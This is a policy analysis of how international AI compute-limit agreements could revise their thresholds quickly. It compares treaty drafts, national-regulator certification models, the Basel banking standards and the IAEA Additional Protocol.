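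In the example above, an American refusal would not stop the change if at least eight other members supported it. All five permanent members could vote against it and still lose to the ten elected ones. This makes the September procedure much faster when a powerful state objects, as long as that state obeys, but it also makes the United States or China much less likely to sign. Environmental treaties that include the United States or Russia are more likely than others to give every party a veto, and an AI limit would affect the strongest states' security more directly than most of those treaties do. MIRI's drafters seem to have drawn the same conclusion, since they say the November council reflects "underlying geopolitical realities".

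The September version is slower for changes to the main text. Under Article XIV of *If Anyone Builds It*, a third of the parties must support considering an amendment, and all parties must accept it. The council can make this easier by recommending a proposal to all the parties, which is approved if none of them rejects it within 90 days. This procedure comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention but leaves out the vote that can override an objection, so one objection stops the proposal.

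If running models replaced training them as the main source of danger, the agreement would need new restrictions rather than revised thresholds. The United States and China could add those restrictions by themselves under the November version, but any of perhaps 190 parties could block them under the September version. The September version would therefore make the thresholds easier to revise but harder to replace with other restrictions.

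The two versions also differ on what happens when the agency doesn't respond. *Article IV* of If Anyone Builds It lets a developer go ahead with a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP if the agency hasn't answered within 30 days, although the agency can extend the period as often as it likes. The November version requires written approval instead, so an overworked agency would delay runs rather than approve them by accident.

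Both versions require a general review every three years. The November commentary acknowledges that this interval may be too long for AI. The long interval matters less than it would in most treaties because the thresholds can change between reviews, but a problem with the main text could go unfixed until the next review.

### Annual reviews and expiry dates

An older proposal has more frequent reviews but no way to turn their findings into new limits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on AI systems above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and safety regulation starting at 10<sup>21</sup>. The draft treaty states that dangerous AI will need less computation over time, and its parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds.

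The draft has no voting rule for these meetings and no amendment clause. It leaves adjusting the thresholds to an international agency, but the parties only promise to negotiate in good faith to create one. Until that agency existed, a state that disliked a lower limit could argue that, under the Vienna Convention's default rule, the change couldn't bind it without its consent. An annual conference would then produce only an updated recommendation, and the old limit would stay in force.

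The definitions raise a similar problem, because both drafts ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP but count operations differently. Miotti's draft counts them at 32-bit precision, where the computer uses 32 binary digits for each number. MIRI's agreement counts them at 16-bit precision, or takes the plain total if that is higher. MIRI's technical body could correct its counting method, but Miotti's draft gives its future agency power only over the thresholds.

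A third approach puts an expiry date on the limit. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how such a limit should end, which earlier proposals had mostly left aside. Finke imagines the NATO countries and China signing a five-year cap on training computation. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the cap. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society, and all the signatories would then have to agree to them. If they couldn't, they could extend the cap for two more years or let it end.

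The idea comes partly from the ozone treaties. Governments agreed in 1985 to study the problem and negotiated specific limits afterwards. Finke would set the limit first, because AI develops too fast for states to wait for the science. While it is in place, experts would decide when it is safe to lift.

Finke's proposed ban would expire if the signatories couldn't agree on anything, whereas the ban in MIRI's agreement has no end date and would stay in place if the United States and China couldn't agree on a change. NATO has 32 members, so 33 governments would have to agree to extend Finke's ban. Even if each had an independent 95 per cent chance of agreeing, the extension would usually fail. By contrast, when the US ban on fentanyl-related drugs was about to expire, Congress could extend it by ordinary legislation. Finke suggests that a smaller group of signatories could decide instead, but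 doesn't specify which ones.

Governments that are unsure about the risks can accept a strict limit more easily if it has an expiry date. Finke also lets any of them leave with four months' notice after an extraordinary event, such as a country outside the agreement catching up. The fastest builders have needed about four months to build a frontier data centre. But an expiry date also lets developers prepare for the end of the limit, and companies know exactly when to lobby.

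The proposal is weakest on updates during the five years. It has a procedure for raising the cap on computation but none for lowering it, although Finke points out that such a cap doesn't stop progress in data and algorithms. By the end of the period, developers could stay under the cap and still train far more capable models than the cap allowed at the start.

| Draft | Who can lower the limit | Agreement needed | Fastest route | If they can't agree |
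|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 agreement | Technical body, under a US–China council | Consent of both members | At once, for 30 days | The old limit returns |
| September 2025 treaty | Agency staff, under a 15-member council | Majority of votes cast | At once, with a vote after 24 hours | A majority decides |
| 2023 compute cap | A future agency | Not specified | Yearly conference | The old limit stays |
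| 2026 five-year limit | No procedure for lowering it | – | – | The limit ends after five years |

### The starting numbers

States would have to choose a limit before they could update it, and the proposed limits differ by up to a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements, four of which name a threshold. MIRI's is the strictest, at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. One by Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The other two, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, would allow runs of up to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP but require licences from 10<sup>25</sup>.

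A limit of 10<sup>27</sup> is about twice the largest known training run, so it would not have stopped any publicly known model. A limit of 10<sup>24</sup> is below the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two 2025 models that anyone can download. MIRI's drafters chose this lower limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because they expected better methods to get more from each unit of computation before any agreement took effect. Miotti was the lead author of *A Narrow Path*, so he proposed both a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> in 2023 and a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> in 2025.

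If efficiency triples each year, a thousandfold difference between limits corresponds to a little over six years of progress. The strictest limit, if adopted and never revised, would in about six years allow models as capable as those the loosest limit allows on its first day. The choice of initial limit can therefore matter as much as several years of timely updates.

The starting limit also affects which disputes come later. With a limit of 10<sup>27</sup>, governments could sign without asking any company to cancel a known project, but each later cut would probably disrupt some company's plans. With a limit of 10<sup>24</sup>, the worst argument would come during the negotiations, when a state can refuse to join. Later cuts would affect smaller runs, which matter less to the leading companies but involve many more developers.

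*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* also limit a computing system's speed, to 10<sup>19</sup> and 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second respectively. At 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, a system would need more than three years to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. A speed limit gives officials more time to notice a large training run, but better methods make it outdated, just as they do a limit on total computation.

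### Does a halt need fewer updates?

If an agreement could stop training methods from improving, a compute threshold would hardly go out of date. This is the main reason MIRI's draft restricts research as well as computation. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, the usual estimate, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters, and eventually home computers.

Even an imperfect research ban would help. Without a ban, a threefold yearly gain makes a fixed limit drift by a factor of 27 in the three years between reviews. If a ban halved the pace of progress, the limit would drift by a factor of about 5. If the ban cut the pace to a tenth, the limit would drift by a factor of 1.4, and a review every three years would be enough as long as progress was steady.

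Progress isn't always steady. According to one estimate in the draft, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years of normal progress in a single step. A secret laboratory or a country outside the agreement could make a similar discovery, and the first sign might be a finished model. A halt makes such surprises less frequent, but the agency still needs the emergency power to respond to them.

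The approved list of techniques also reduces the need for updates. Above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, MIRI's agreement bans a new training method until the technical body approves it, whereas a new drug or poison is usually legal until somebody adds it to a list of banned substances. If the technical body falls behind, developers have to wait, but the public doesn't face a new risk in the meantime. The ban also delays harmless work, so the technical body can make exceptions, for example for medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Companies would probably ask for more and more exceptions.

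The research ban would also need updating, and its boundary is harder to define than a numerical limit. Officials would have to decide which work on mathematics, chip design or data makes AI training more efficient, and a government could reasonably object that the ban had spread into ordinary science. MIRI hopes to keep the ban narrow and expects it to be enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

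That last assumption has already weakened. The drafters acknowledge that if AI could automate much of AI research, limits on training would no longer be enough, and governments would need more intrusive controls on how people run existing models. By November 2026, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a week, many in software engineering and machine learning. An agreement written a year earlier might therefore need a change to its main text before it took effect. New ways of prompting an old model can also make it more capable without any training, and under the draft, the technical body would monitor for this.

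An agreement that permits progress needs more frequent changes than a halt does, and in both directions. Officials have to tighten it when a smaller model gains a dangerous ability, and loosen it when an ability turns out to be harmless so that companies don't spend money on precautions that protect nobody. A halt mostly doesn't need loosening until the parties face the very large decision of whether to end it. MIRI's draft suggests conditions for ending it, such as a long record of success in making AI safe and a consensus among experts, but either the United States or China could keep the halt in place for as long as it wished.

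A halt seems to need fewer routine updates if the research ban works. But governments have to give up far more control at the start, and the remaining changes concern the agreement's scope, where states are most likely to disagree.

### A framework first, limits later

Governments that can't agree on a limit could begin with a framework convention. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas compare this option with separate treaties on narrower subjects. They expect that, without a common framework, the United States and its allies might form one group focused on model safety, while China might lead another that puts more weight on sharing AI's benefits. A convention with broad duties might bring both into one system, because each side could accept it before settling the details.

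A convention would also let states postpone decisions they don't yet know how to make. The effects of a new technology are hard to predict early on, and by the time they are clear, the technology is often too widespread to control easily. Because treaties are so hard to amend, a detailed one written in a hurry might leave states with the wrong rule for decades. Under a convention, they can write a protocol when they understand the problem better.

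This method has usually been slow. The Kyoto Protocol took effect eleven years after the climate convention, and the Paris Agreement eleven years after that. The two main protocols to the biodiversity convention took effect ten and twenty-one years after it. The ozone treaties are the main exception, as the Montreal Protocol took effect only four months after its convention. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states tend to choose a framework because they are deadlocked, in which case the protocols will be difficult too. Some governments may also do no more than the framework's vague duties require.

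Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a convention with specific bans and inspections where states already agree, and general duties elsewhere. It would list the protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and offer economic benefits to states that comply. If full verification wasn't possible at first, a conference of the parties could develop a basic verification system without a new protocol.

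The deadlines are the least convincing part of the proposal. Europe's standards bodies missed theirs for the AI Act, and the EU responded by postponing the rules. A convention would need a default outcome if states missed the date, such as a provisional limit, but the proposal doesn't include one. States that couldn't agree on a protocol would probably resist such a limit too.

A framework convention makes it easier to add a new subject, such as the computation used to run models, but doesn't by itself make it easier to revise a threshold. Once a protocol contains a limit, how quickly that limit can be revised depends on the protocol's own voting rule. Without something like the Montreal Protocol's adjustments, a protocol on AI could be as slow to change as any other treaty.

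### The World AI Cooperation Organization

While researchers were drafting treaties for a joint US–China body, China founded an organisation of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that representatives signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) reports that by November the organisation had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement.

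The organisation will be based in Shanghai. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists its aims, including wider cooperation, better access to AI technology and services, and safe and ethical AI. China's foreign ministry has emphasised practical help for developing countries, including training and other support for building their own abilities. These tasks need money and staff more than legal force. The organisation can update an outdated training course without asking any state to accept a new obligation.

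The announced aims do not include setting a compute threshold, approving training runs or inspecting data centres. The official accounts describe the agreement's principles, such as "extensive consultation", but give no voting or amendment rules, so they do not show whether a majority could bind a member that objected. "Consultation" suggests a preference for consensus, though many organisations that prefer consensus also allow votes.

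The organisation resembles the China-led group that Villalobos and Maas had described, both in its membership and in its emphasis on sharing benefits. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, compares the rivalry between the United States and China over AI with the Cold War. Separate organisations could still help their own members, and countries that want access to AI may care more about this help than about limits on the largest models. But the United States is not among the announced members, so even if the organisation gained the power to set and revise limits, those limits would not cover most of the leading developers.

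## Could national regulators supply the speed instead?

States could also agree only on what the rules should achieve and how to check one another's compliance, and let national regulators set the limits. A regulator could then change its own limit without waiting for other countries to ratify the change, and no government would have to accept a limit it had voted against. US agencies can revise a rule in about a year when their leaders want the revision and few people resist it. The difficulty is getting enough other countries to make the same change.

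### Certifying countries rather than companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues set out the most detailed plan of this kind in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They propose an International AI Organization modelled on ICAO, the IMO and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. The new organization would cover only civilian AI, because they expect arms control to take longer.

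Governments with leading AI industries would first build their own regulators and help other countries build similar ones. The organisation and these regulators would then agree on minimum standards. Under one possible standard, every country would require a licence to train a model using more than about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP or to run a data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Licensed data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed AI companies.

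Next, the organisation would audit each country to check whether it had put the standards into law and whether its regulator could enforce them. The organisation would certify countries that passed, but not individual companies or models.

Countries would want the certificate to protect their trade. Members would refuse to import goods from an uncertified country if its AI had gone into them, and could also refuse to sell it advanced chips. Aviation already works somewhat like this. If the FAA finds that a country doesn't supervise its airlines to ICAO's standards, it can stop those airlines from flying to the United States.

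In a stricter version, a country would have to write these trade restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. Governments are often reluctant to punish a state that breaks an agreement, since each would rather leave that to someone else. Here the restrictions would apply automatically, and a government that wanted to spare a violator would have to change its law. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this version would be harder to launch. They also warn that if a few important markets left, the others might drop the requirement or abandon the arrangement.

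The proposed organisation might not need a treaty, since the International Organization for Standardization sets thousands of technical standards without one. Trager and colleagues wanted states to agree on the proposed organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. Their precedent is the Chicago Convention on aviation, which 52 governments negotiated in just over a month in 1944. More than three years after the proposal, nobody has set up the organisation.

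### What happens when a standard changes

Suppose a company finds a training method that needs a tenth of the usual computation. Its national regulator could lower the licensing threshold without consulting anyone abroad, because the international standard is a minimum. The company and its government would prefer not to tell foreign officials about the method. Trager and colleagues suggest that it may be enough for the home regulator to know about the method while it stays in one country.

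Once the method spreads, other countries need to act too. The home government could recommend a lower international threshold without explaining why, much as governments give the IAEA intelligence without revealing how they got it. This would be less persuasive than a recommendation with an explanation. Regulators could also estimate efficiency from each model's benchmark scores and the computation used to train it, without learning the method.

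The organisation would then have to lower the minimum, each country would have to change its rules, and auditors would have to check those changes. Trager and colleagues call rapid updating essential, but leave open how the organisation would vote and how long countries would have to comply. A country with the old threshold would keep its certificate until the compliance deadline.

A certificate can also stay valid after the regulator's oversight gets worse. Travel Industry Today's *POOR MARKS FOR FLIGHT SAFETY* describes a confidential draft audit in which ICAO gave Canada 64 out of 100 for its oversight of flight safety. Canada had scored more than 95 per cent in ICAO's previous report, in 2005.

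The threat of losing trade is weakest against the countries that matter most. A small country could hardly do without access to the main AI markets. But if the United States failed an audit, the other members would have to block American AI products that their own companies use, and the United States might threaten them with tariffs, as it did supporters of the shipping charge. Software is also harder to stop at a border than an aircraft.

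### A treaty run by national institutes

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. The conditional AI safety treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* would have these institutes set and revise the compute threshold and decide how to count the computation. They could also add other measures if training compute became a poor guide to risk.

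Above the threshold, institutes or other public bodies would test each model periodically during development, with access to its inner workings where necessary. Accredited private auditors would check the company's security and risk management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing power they used. The treaty is conditional because development could continue unless the institutes found an unacceptable risk. Governments would then have to ensure that the developer paused. To be effective, the treaty would have to include both the United States and China, and ideally it would also cover military models.

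As in MIRI's draft, the officials who set the threshold would also see the test results, which could shorten the update lag. The proposal cites researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who recommend revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. The usual estimate is that a threshold drifts by a factor of only 1.2 in that time.

The proposal doesn't explain how the institutes would decide together. Each would have a veto if they all had to agree, but their thresholds could diverge if each set its own. Institutes may also be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own countries, because these tests require security clearances and deep access to the model. Other countries would then have to accept the American institute's verdict on American companies and the Chinese institute's verdict on Chinese ones. A government that saw a model as important to national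 security could pressure its own institute.

Even without such pressure, institutes could disagree about what a test result means. The UK institute has said that current tests can't certify a system as safe. A model that fails to answer hard biology questions probably can't help anyone build a biological weapon, but one that answers them well might not be much help to a beginner. If a model did answer them well, one institute might order a pause while another asked for more evidence.

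### Building an agency in phases

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects an international agency to grow out of the institutes' work in five phases. The institutes would first test a new generation of models, then develop ways to share data and run tests together. Governments would use the regular AI summits to turn the shared methods into common standards. Officials would then start to monitor compliance, partly by comparing what companies publish with the rules and with independent findings. In the last phase, they would try out inspections of data centres.

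The early phases need no treaty. If the institutes agree on the best way to test for a certain danger, and each country then requires that test at home, the method becomes an international standard in practice. They could later improve the method in the same way. Belfield points out that the IAEA also started small. Its first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

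Belfield would eventually add an agreement on advanced chips, under which a country could import them only if the agency had certified that country's regulation. This resembles the export controls in the certification model, but Belfield's agency would monitor companies and data centres as well as governments. Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would have less effect if developers no longer needed huge concentrations of chips, either because algorithms improved or because training could be spread over many sites, and that building these institutions may take decades.

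### What the network of institutes has done

The network Belfield wanted to build on dates from November 2024. Its ten members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Some members have tested models together. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In July 2025 a larger group published the results of an exercise that tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The exercise was mainly meant to improve testing methods, not to decide whether a model should be on sale.

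In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and changed the network's name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) describes this as a renewed focus on measurement and names the United Kingdom as the network's coordinator. The American institute reported a "preliminary consensus" on automated testing, and NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses the institute, said in the same statement that it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

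The members completed their first joint guidance in 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, the guidance advises independent evaluators on choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's full abilities and making results comparable. The members plan further guidance, particularly on AI agents. Such guidance is useful preparation for common rules, because two countries can't enforce the same capability limit if they measure the capability differently.

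But the network has no power to set a threshold, make a company submit a model or stop a release. Any such power has to come from its members' own laws, and most members have given their institutes very little. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of 19 countries and the European Union, leaving out the United States and China. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI could act on their findings. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

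The network has therefore reached roughly the second of Belfield's five phases. To go much further, its members would have to agree on which results are unacceptable and pass laws that let regulators act on them.

### The precedent of banking

Banking regulators have worked this way for decades. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision was founded in 1974 after the failure of a German bank disrupted foreign exchange markets. It brings together central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions and agrees on standards by consensus. These standards have no legal force, so each member has to put them into its own rules.

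After the 2008 financial crisis, the committee wrote Basel III, which made banks rely more on shareholders' money and hold more assets they could sell quickly. It published the main standards in December 2010 and asked members to apply them from January 2013. Only 11 of its 27 member jurisdictions had final rules in force on time. The United States and the European Union started a year late, just over three years after publication. In that time, a compute threshold would drift by a factor of about 27.

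The committee agreed on a second set of Basel III reforms in December 2017, mainly to stop banks from using their own models to make their loans look safer than they were. These reforms have taken much longer to implement.

| Jurisdiction | Main rules took effect | Time since the 2017 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | January 2023 | 5 years |
| Canada | Early 2023 | 5 years |
| China | January 2024 | 6 years |
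| Japan | March 2024 | 6 years |
| European Union | January 2025, without the new market-risk rules | 7 years |
| United Kingdom | Planned for January 2027 | 9 years |
| United States | No final rule by the end of 2025 | More than 8 years |

The committee planned part of this delay. It originally set the start for January 2022 because banks need time to raise capital and change their systems. On 27 March 2020, early in the pandemic, its oversight body postponed the start by a year. A body whose standards aren't legally binding can change them within weeks, although this change gave everyone more time, which few banks opposed.

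The later delays are more worrying for AI. American regulators proposed their rules in July 2023, and the large banks campaigned hard against them. The United Kingdom then postponed its own start to 2027, partly to wait until American plans were clearer. The European Commission used a delegated act to postpone its market-risk rules until 2027, so that European banks wouldn't be at a disadvantage. Each government could have gone ahead alone, but none wanted its banks to bear a cost that foreign competitors avoided.

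Countries can also adopt a standard on time but weaken it. In 2014 the Basel Committee's reviewers rated the EU's version of Basel III "materially non-compliant", partly because it exempted many derivatives contracts from a capital charge. The EU faced no penalty and kept the exemption. Other countries could at least learn from the review where the EU's rules were weaker than the standard.

Basel's early history is more encouraging for Trager and colleagues, who would let a small group of countries begin. The United States and the United Kingdom announced a joint capital standard in January 1987. Japan, whose banks were expanding in New York and London, reached an agreement with them later that year, and the whole Basel Committee adopted a standard in 1988. More than 100 countries eventually followed it. Two countries with large enough markets can start an international standard, but for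 AI they would probably have to be the United States and China, which disagree more than the United States and the United Kingdom did.

### Why one lax country matters

If companies can move their training abroad, protection depends on the last important country to change its rules, which makes a quick update about as hard as winning a unanimous vote. If five countries have the data centres for frontier training, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of adopting a lower limit within a year, the chance that all five will do so is 33 per cent. In practice, a large country that moves early may persuade the others, but in banking an American delay encouraged other delays.

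Trager and colleagues worry about a "race to the bottom", in which governments relax their rules to help their own companies. They also describe an opposing pressure from companies under strict rules, which want their foreign competitors to face the same ones. This may have been one reason American industry supported the Montreal Protocol.

A single large market can sometimes raise standards elsewhere by regulating what companies sell there. How well this works for AI is disputed. In their review of earlier research, Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that AI developers can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the extra documents that European law requires. They also cite the opposing view that companies would apply the European safety measures worldwide, because the EU's code of practice affects the model itself and making a separate model for each market would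 be expensive.

Both may be right about different rules. A company can easily write an additional risk report for one market, but it can't train the same model safely for Europe and carelessly for everyone else. But control over sales isn't enough for a limit on training. A model that a country bars for exceeding its limit still exists, and someone could steal it or use it against that country from abroad.

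### Countries without a capable regulator

National rules also depend on officials who understand the technology. Schwab and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing risks, evaluating models, banning certain uses or capabilities, and reporting incidents. Only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. About four in five of the bodies responsible for the provisions had mandates older than the rules on general-purpose AI, so many governments were relying on regulators they had created for other purposes.

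Most of these countries don't have a company that could train a frontier model, so their weak regulators are less of a problem for enforcing a limit on training than for overseeing how models are used. That could change if training becomes cheaper or companies look for places with lighter rules. By then, a country would need a regulator that could inspect a large data centre, and building that regulator from nothing would take years.

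Trager and colleagues propose letting such a country ask the international organisation to monitor its companies. The organisation would do the technical work, and the country's own government would impose any penalties. Because the service would be voluntary, the government would give up less control than under compulsory inspections. It would also not have to pay to keep its own experts up to date each time the standards changed. The countries with the most advanced companies would probably refuse, since inspectors might learn trade secrets, so their regulators would still have to be trustworthy.

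### Can standards work without legal force?

*International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews the work of the researchers Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, who think a binding AI treaty is out of reach for now because governments compete with one another and ratification is slow. They expect more from non-binding agreements and shared principles, which governments can adopt quickly, as they did with the Paris Call, and which may lead to binding rules later.

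Countries sometimes follow non-binding standards. FATF's recommendations aren't a treaty, yet Ho and colleagues note that many countries outside its full membership adopt them out of self-interest. According to Trager and colleagues, 76 per cent of countries complied with the recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. This is good evidence that countries will change their laws without a treaty obligation, although the improvement took ten years and doesn't show that money laundering fell.

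FATF also puts pressure on governments by publishing lists of countries with weak controls. Banks elsewhere may check customers from those countries more closely or refuse to deal with them, so a listed country can lose foreign business even though it has broken no treaty. FATF's success is therefore better evidence for standards backed by trade or finance than for purely voluntary ones. A 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which both *International Agreements on AI Safety* and Trager and colleagues cite, likewise found that treaties were more likely to work if they concerned trade or finance and had means of enforcement.

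A government will follow a voluntary standard if the benefits, including any penalties it avoids, outweigh the burdens. Using a common format for test results takes little effort and saves companies from repeating the same tests for several countries. The network of institutes can therefore update its testing advice, and its members have good reasons to follow it even though it isn't legally binding.

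A lower training limit is different, because a government whose company had to cancel a training run would bear much of the loss, while other countries would get most of the added safety. *International Agreements on AI Safety* therefore recommends a binding treaty despite the political obstacles. Under the treaty, national institutes would revise the threshold and governments would be legally required to enforce a pause.

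## Which features would let an international agency keep pace?

National institutes that jointly revised a binding threshold would need a way to decide together, so in practice they would form an international agency, whose speed would depend on its design. Each design feature can be judged by how much update lag it removes and how much control states lose by accepting it. The best evidence comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had to repair its own rules after a serious failure.

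### How the IAEA repaired its rules

States founded the IAEA in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and check that nobody diverted it to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, members without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with the agency and declare all their nuclear material. Iraq had signed one, but in mid-1991, after the Gulf War, IAEA inspectors concluded that Iraq had been running a secret programme to enrich uranium.

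Iraq had done some of its secret work in buildings next to ones the agency was inspecting, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010). The agreement mostly confined inspectors to certain points in the facilities Iraq had declared and gave them little information about the rest of the country.

The first fixes came quickly, about eight months after the discovery, because they relied on existing agreements rather than a new treaty. Hansard (1992), the record of the British Parliament, reports that in February 1992 the agency's Board of Governors reaffirmed its right to make special inspections at places a state had not declared. The Board also accepted a proposal that states hand over the designs of new facilities earlier. But a legal right to inspect doesn't guarantee access, as North Korea showed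 when it refused a special inspection in 1993.

Other repairs needed new legal authority and took much longer. The agency studied and tested its options for several years before the Board set up a drafting committee in June 1996. Any member could take part, and IAEA records show that 61 states attended the first meetings. The Board approved the model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, in May 1997, nearly six years after the discovery. If training efficiency tripled each year, a fixed compute threshold would be out of date by a factor of about 600 over that period.

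The model did not bind a state until that state concluded its own protocol with the agency. IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* shows how much the timing varied. The Board approved protocols for Australia and Armenia on the same day in September 1997. Australia's entered into force within three months, but Armenia's took almost seven years. The Board approved Algeria's protocol in 2004, but Algeria did not sign it until 2018, and it was still not in force at the end of 2024.

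| Step | Who had to agree | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller use of existing powers | The Board | About 8 months after the discovery |
| Study and drafting of new powers | Agency staff, in consultation with members | About 4 more years |
| Negotiation of the model protocol | A committee open to all members, then the Board | 11 months |
| Acceptance | Each state separately | From 3 months to more than 28 years |

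Acceptance by states was the slowest step by far. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 144 states with a protocol in force in June 2025 and 47 with a safeguards agreement but no protocol. Even a minor correction can stall at this step. In 2005 the Board replaced a standard text that had suspended most checks in states with very little nuclear material. Each state only had to exchange letters with the agency to adopt the new text, but 13 were still using the old one twenty years later.

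Some governments refuse the protocol on principle. Hiroshima for Peace quotes Brazil's view that voluntary measures "shall not be turned into legal safeguards obligations". Others bargain over it. Iran applied it from 2016 to 2021 as part of a nuclear deal, which collapsed after the United States left. Geo News' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia's July nuclear agreement with the United States doesn't require the protocol. The Saudis are negotiating a substitute with the IAEA. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* says that inspectors could arrive with as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites.

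### The annexes nobody has changed

The negotiators expected technology to change, so they made the protocol's two technical annexes much easier to update. One lists activities that states must report, such as making centrifuge parts, and the other lists equipment whose export they must report. The 35-member Board can amend either annex on the advice of a working group of experts, and the change takes effect four months later in every protocol at once. Some governments had wanted each state, or the General Conference of all members, to approve changes too. *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* (Goodman and Stern, 2023) explains that others resisted because they thought extra approvals would make the process too cumbersome.

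As of 2023, the Board had never used this power. The export annex copied a list kept by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal association of exporting countries. Between 1995 and 2019 the group's list went from its second revision to its fourteenth, while the annex stayed the same. *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (Mayhew 2023) describes 12 technologies that the annexes omit or cover poorly, including equipment for newer ways of reprocessing spent fuel. One annex entry defines coolant pumps by an outdated version of an American engineering standard.

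A four-month procedure helps only if someone starts it. According to Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations of the Model Additional Protocol Annexes*, the agency's staff and its member states would each prefer the other to do so. In 2006 the staff suggested a review to a committee on strengthening inspections, but the committee couldn't agree on any recommendations. Some governments may also fear having to change their own laws. Mayhew warns that the longer the procedure goes unused, the more political any use of it will seem.

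This is discouraging for AI, though the two cases differ. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and lists the usual objections to the comparison: AI has far more uses, is harder to detect and develops faster. The difference in speed matters most here. An old list of nuclear equipment still covers much of what inspectors need to know, so governments could neglect it without much harm. An AI agency's members would notice an outdated threshold within a year or two. But the European Commission left its AI threshold unchanged while experts and governments urged it to act, so urgency may not be enough to produce an update.

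### Six features compared

| Feature | What it speeds up | Control that states lose |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate with changeable annexes | Legal effect | Some, but only over subjects in the annexes |
| Small deciding council | The decision | Little for members, a lot for other states |
| Emergency rules that expire | The decision and legal effect, temporarily | Little, if the rules really lapse |
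| Scheduled reviews | The start of the decision | Almost none |
| Automatic formula | The decision, by making it unnecessary | Some, and hard to predict |
| In-house experts with direct access | Noticing the change | A lot, because outsiders see secrets |

**A narrow mandate with changeable annexes** removes the largest delay in the IAEA's history, the wait for each state to accept a change. Governments can more easily accept an agency's power to change annexes if its mandate is narrow, because they know which subjects it could affect. The annexes should be broad enough to include the method of measurement as well as the number. The IAEA's basic safeguards agreements have aged better than the protocol's annexes partly because, as Goodman and Stern point out, they describe what inspectors must achieve in terms that fit any nuclear technology.

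**A small council** reaches decisions faster, but states without a seat lose influence. The IAEA's negotiators reached a reasonable compromise in which the Board decides, but any member of the agency can send an expert to the working group that advises it. This works only if the group can't delay the decision. The IAEA's working group would normally seek consensus, but it could also give the Board a set of options. An AI agency should give its experts a deadline, after which the council could vote with or without their advice.

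**Emergency rules** give the agency time to use its slower procedure, so they should last at least as long as that procedure takes. If experts need two months to advise the council and an annex change takes effect four months after the vote, a thirty-day emergency rule would leave a gap of five months. A six-month rule would cover the whole procedure, but it would let an official restrict companies for six months without the council's approval. Shortening the wait after the vote would close part of the gap and take less control away from the council.

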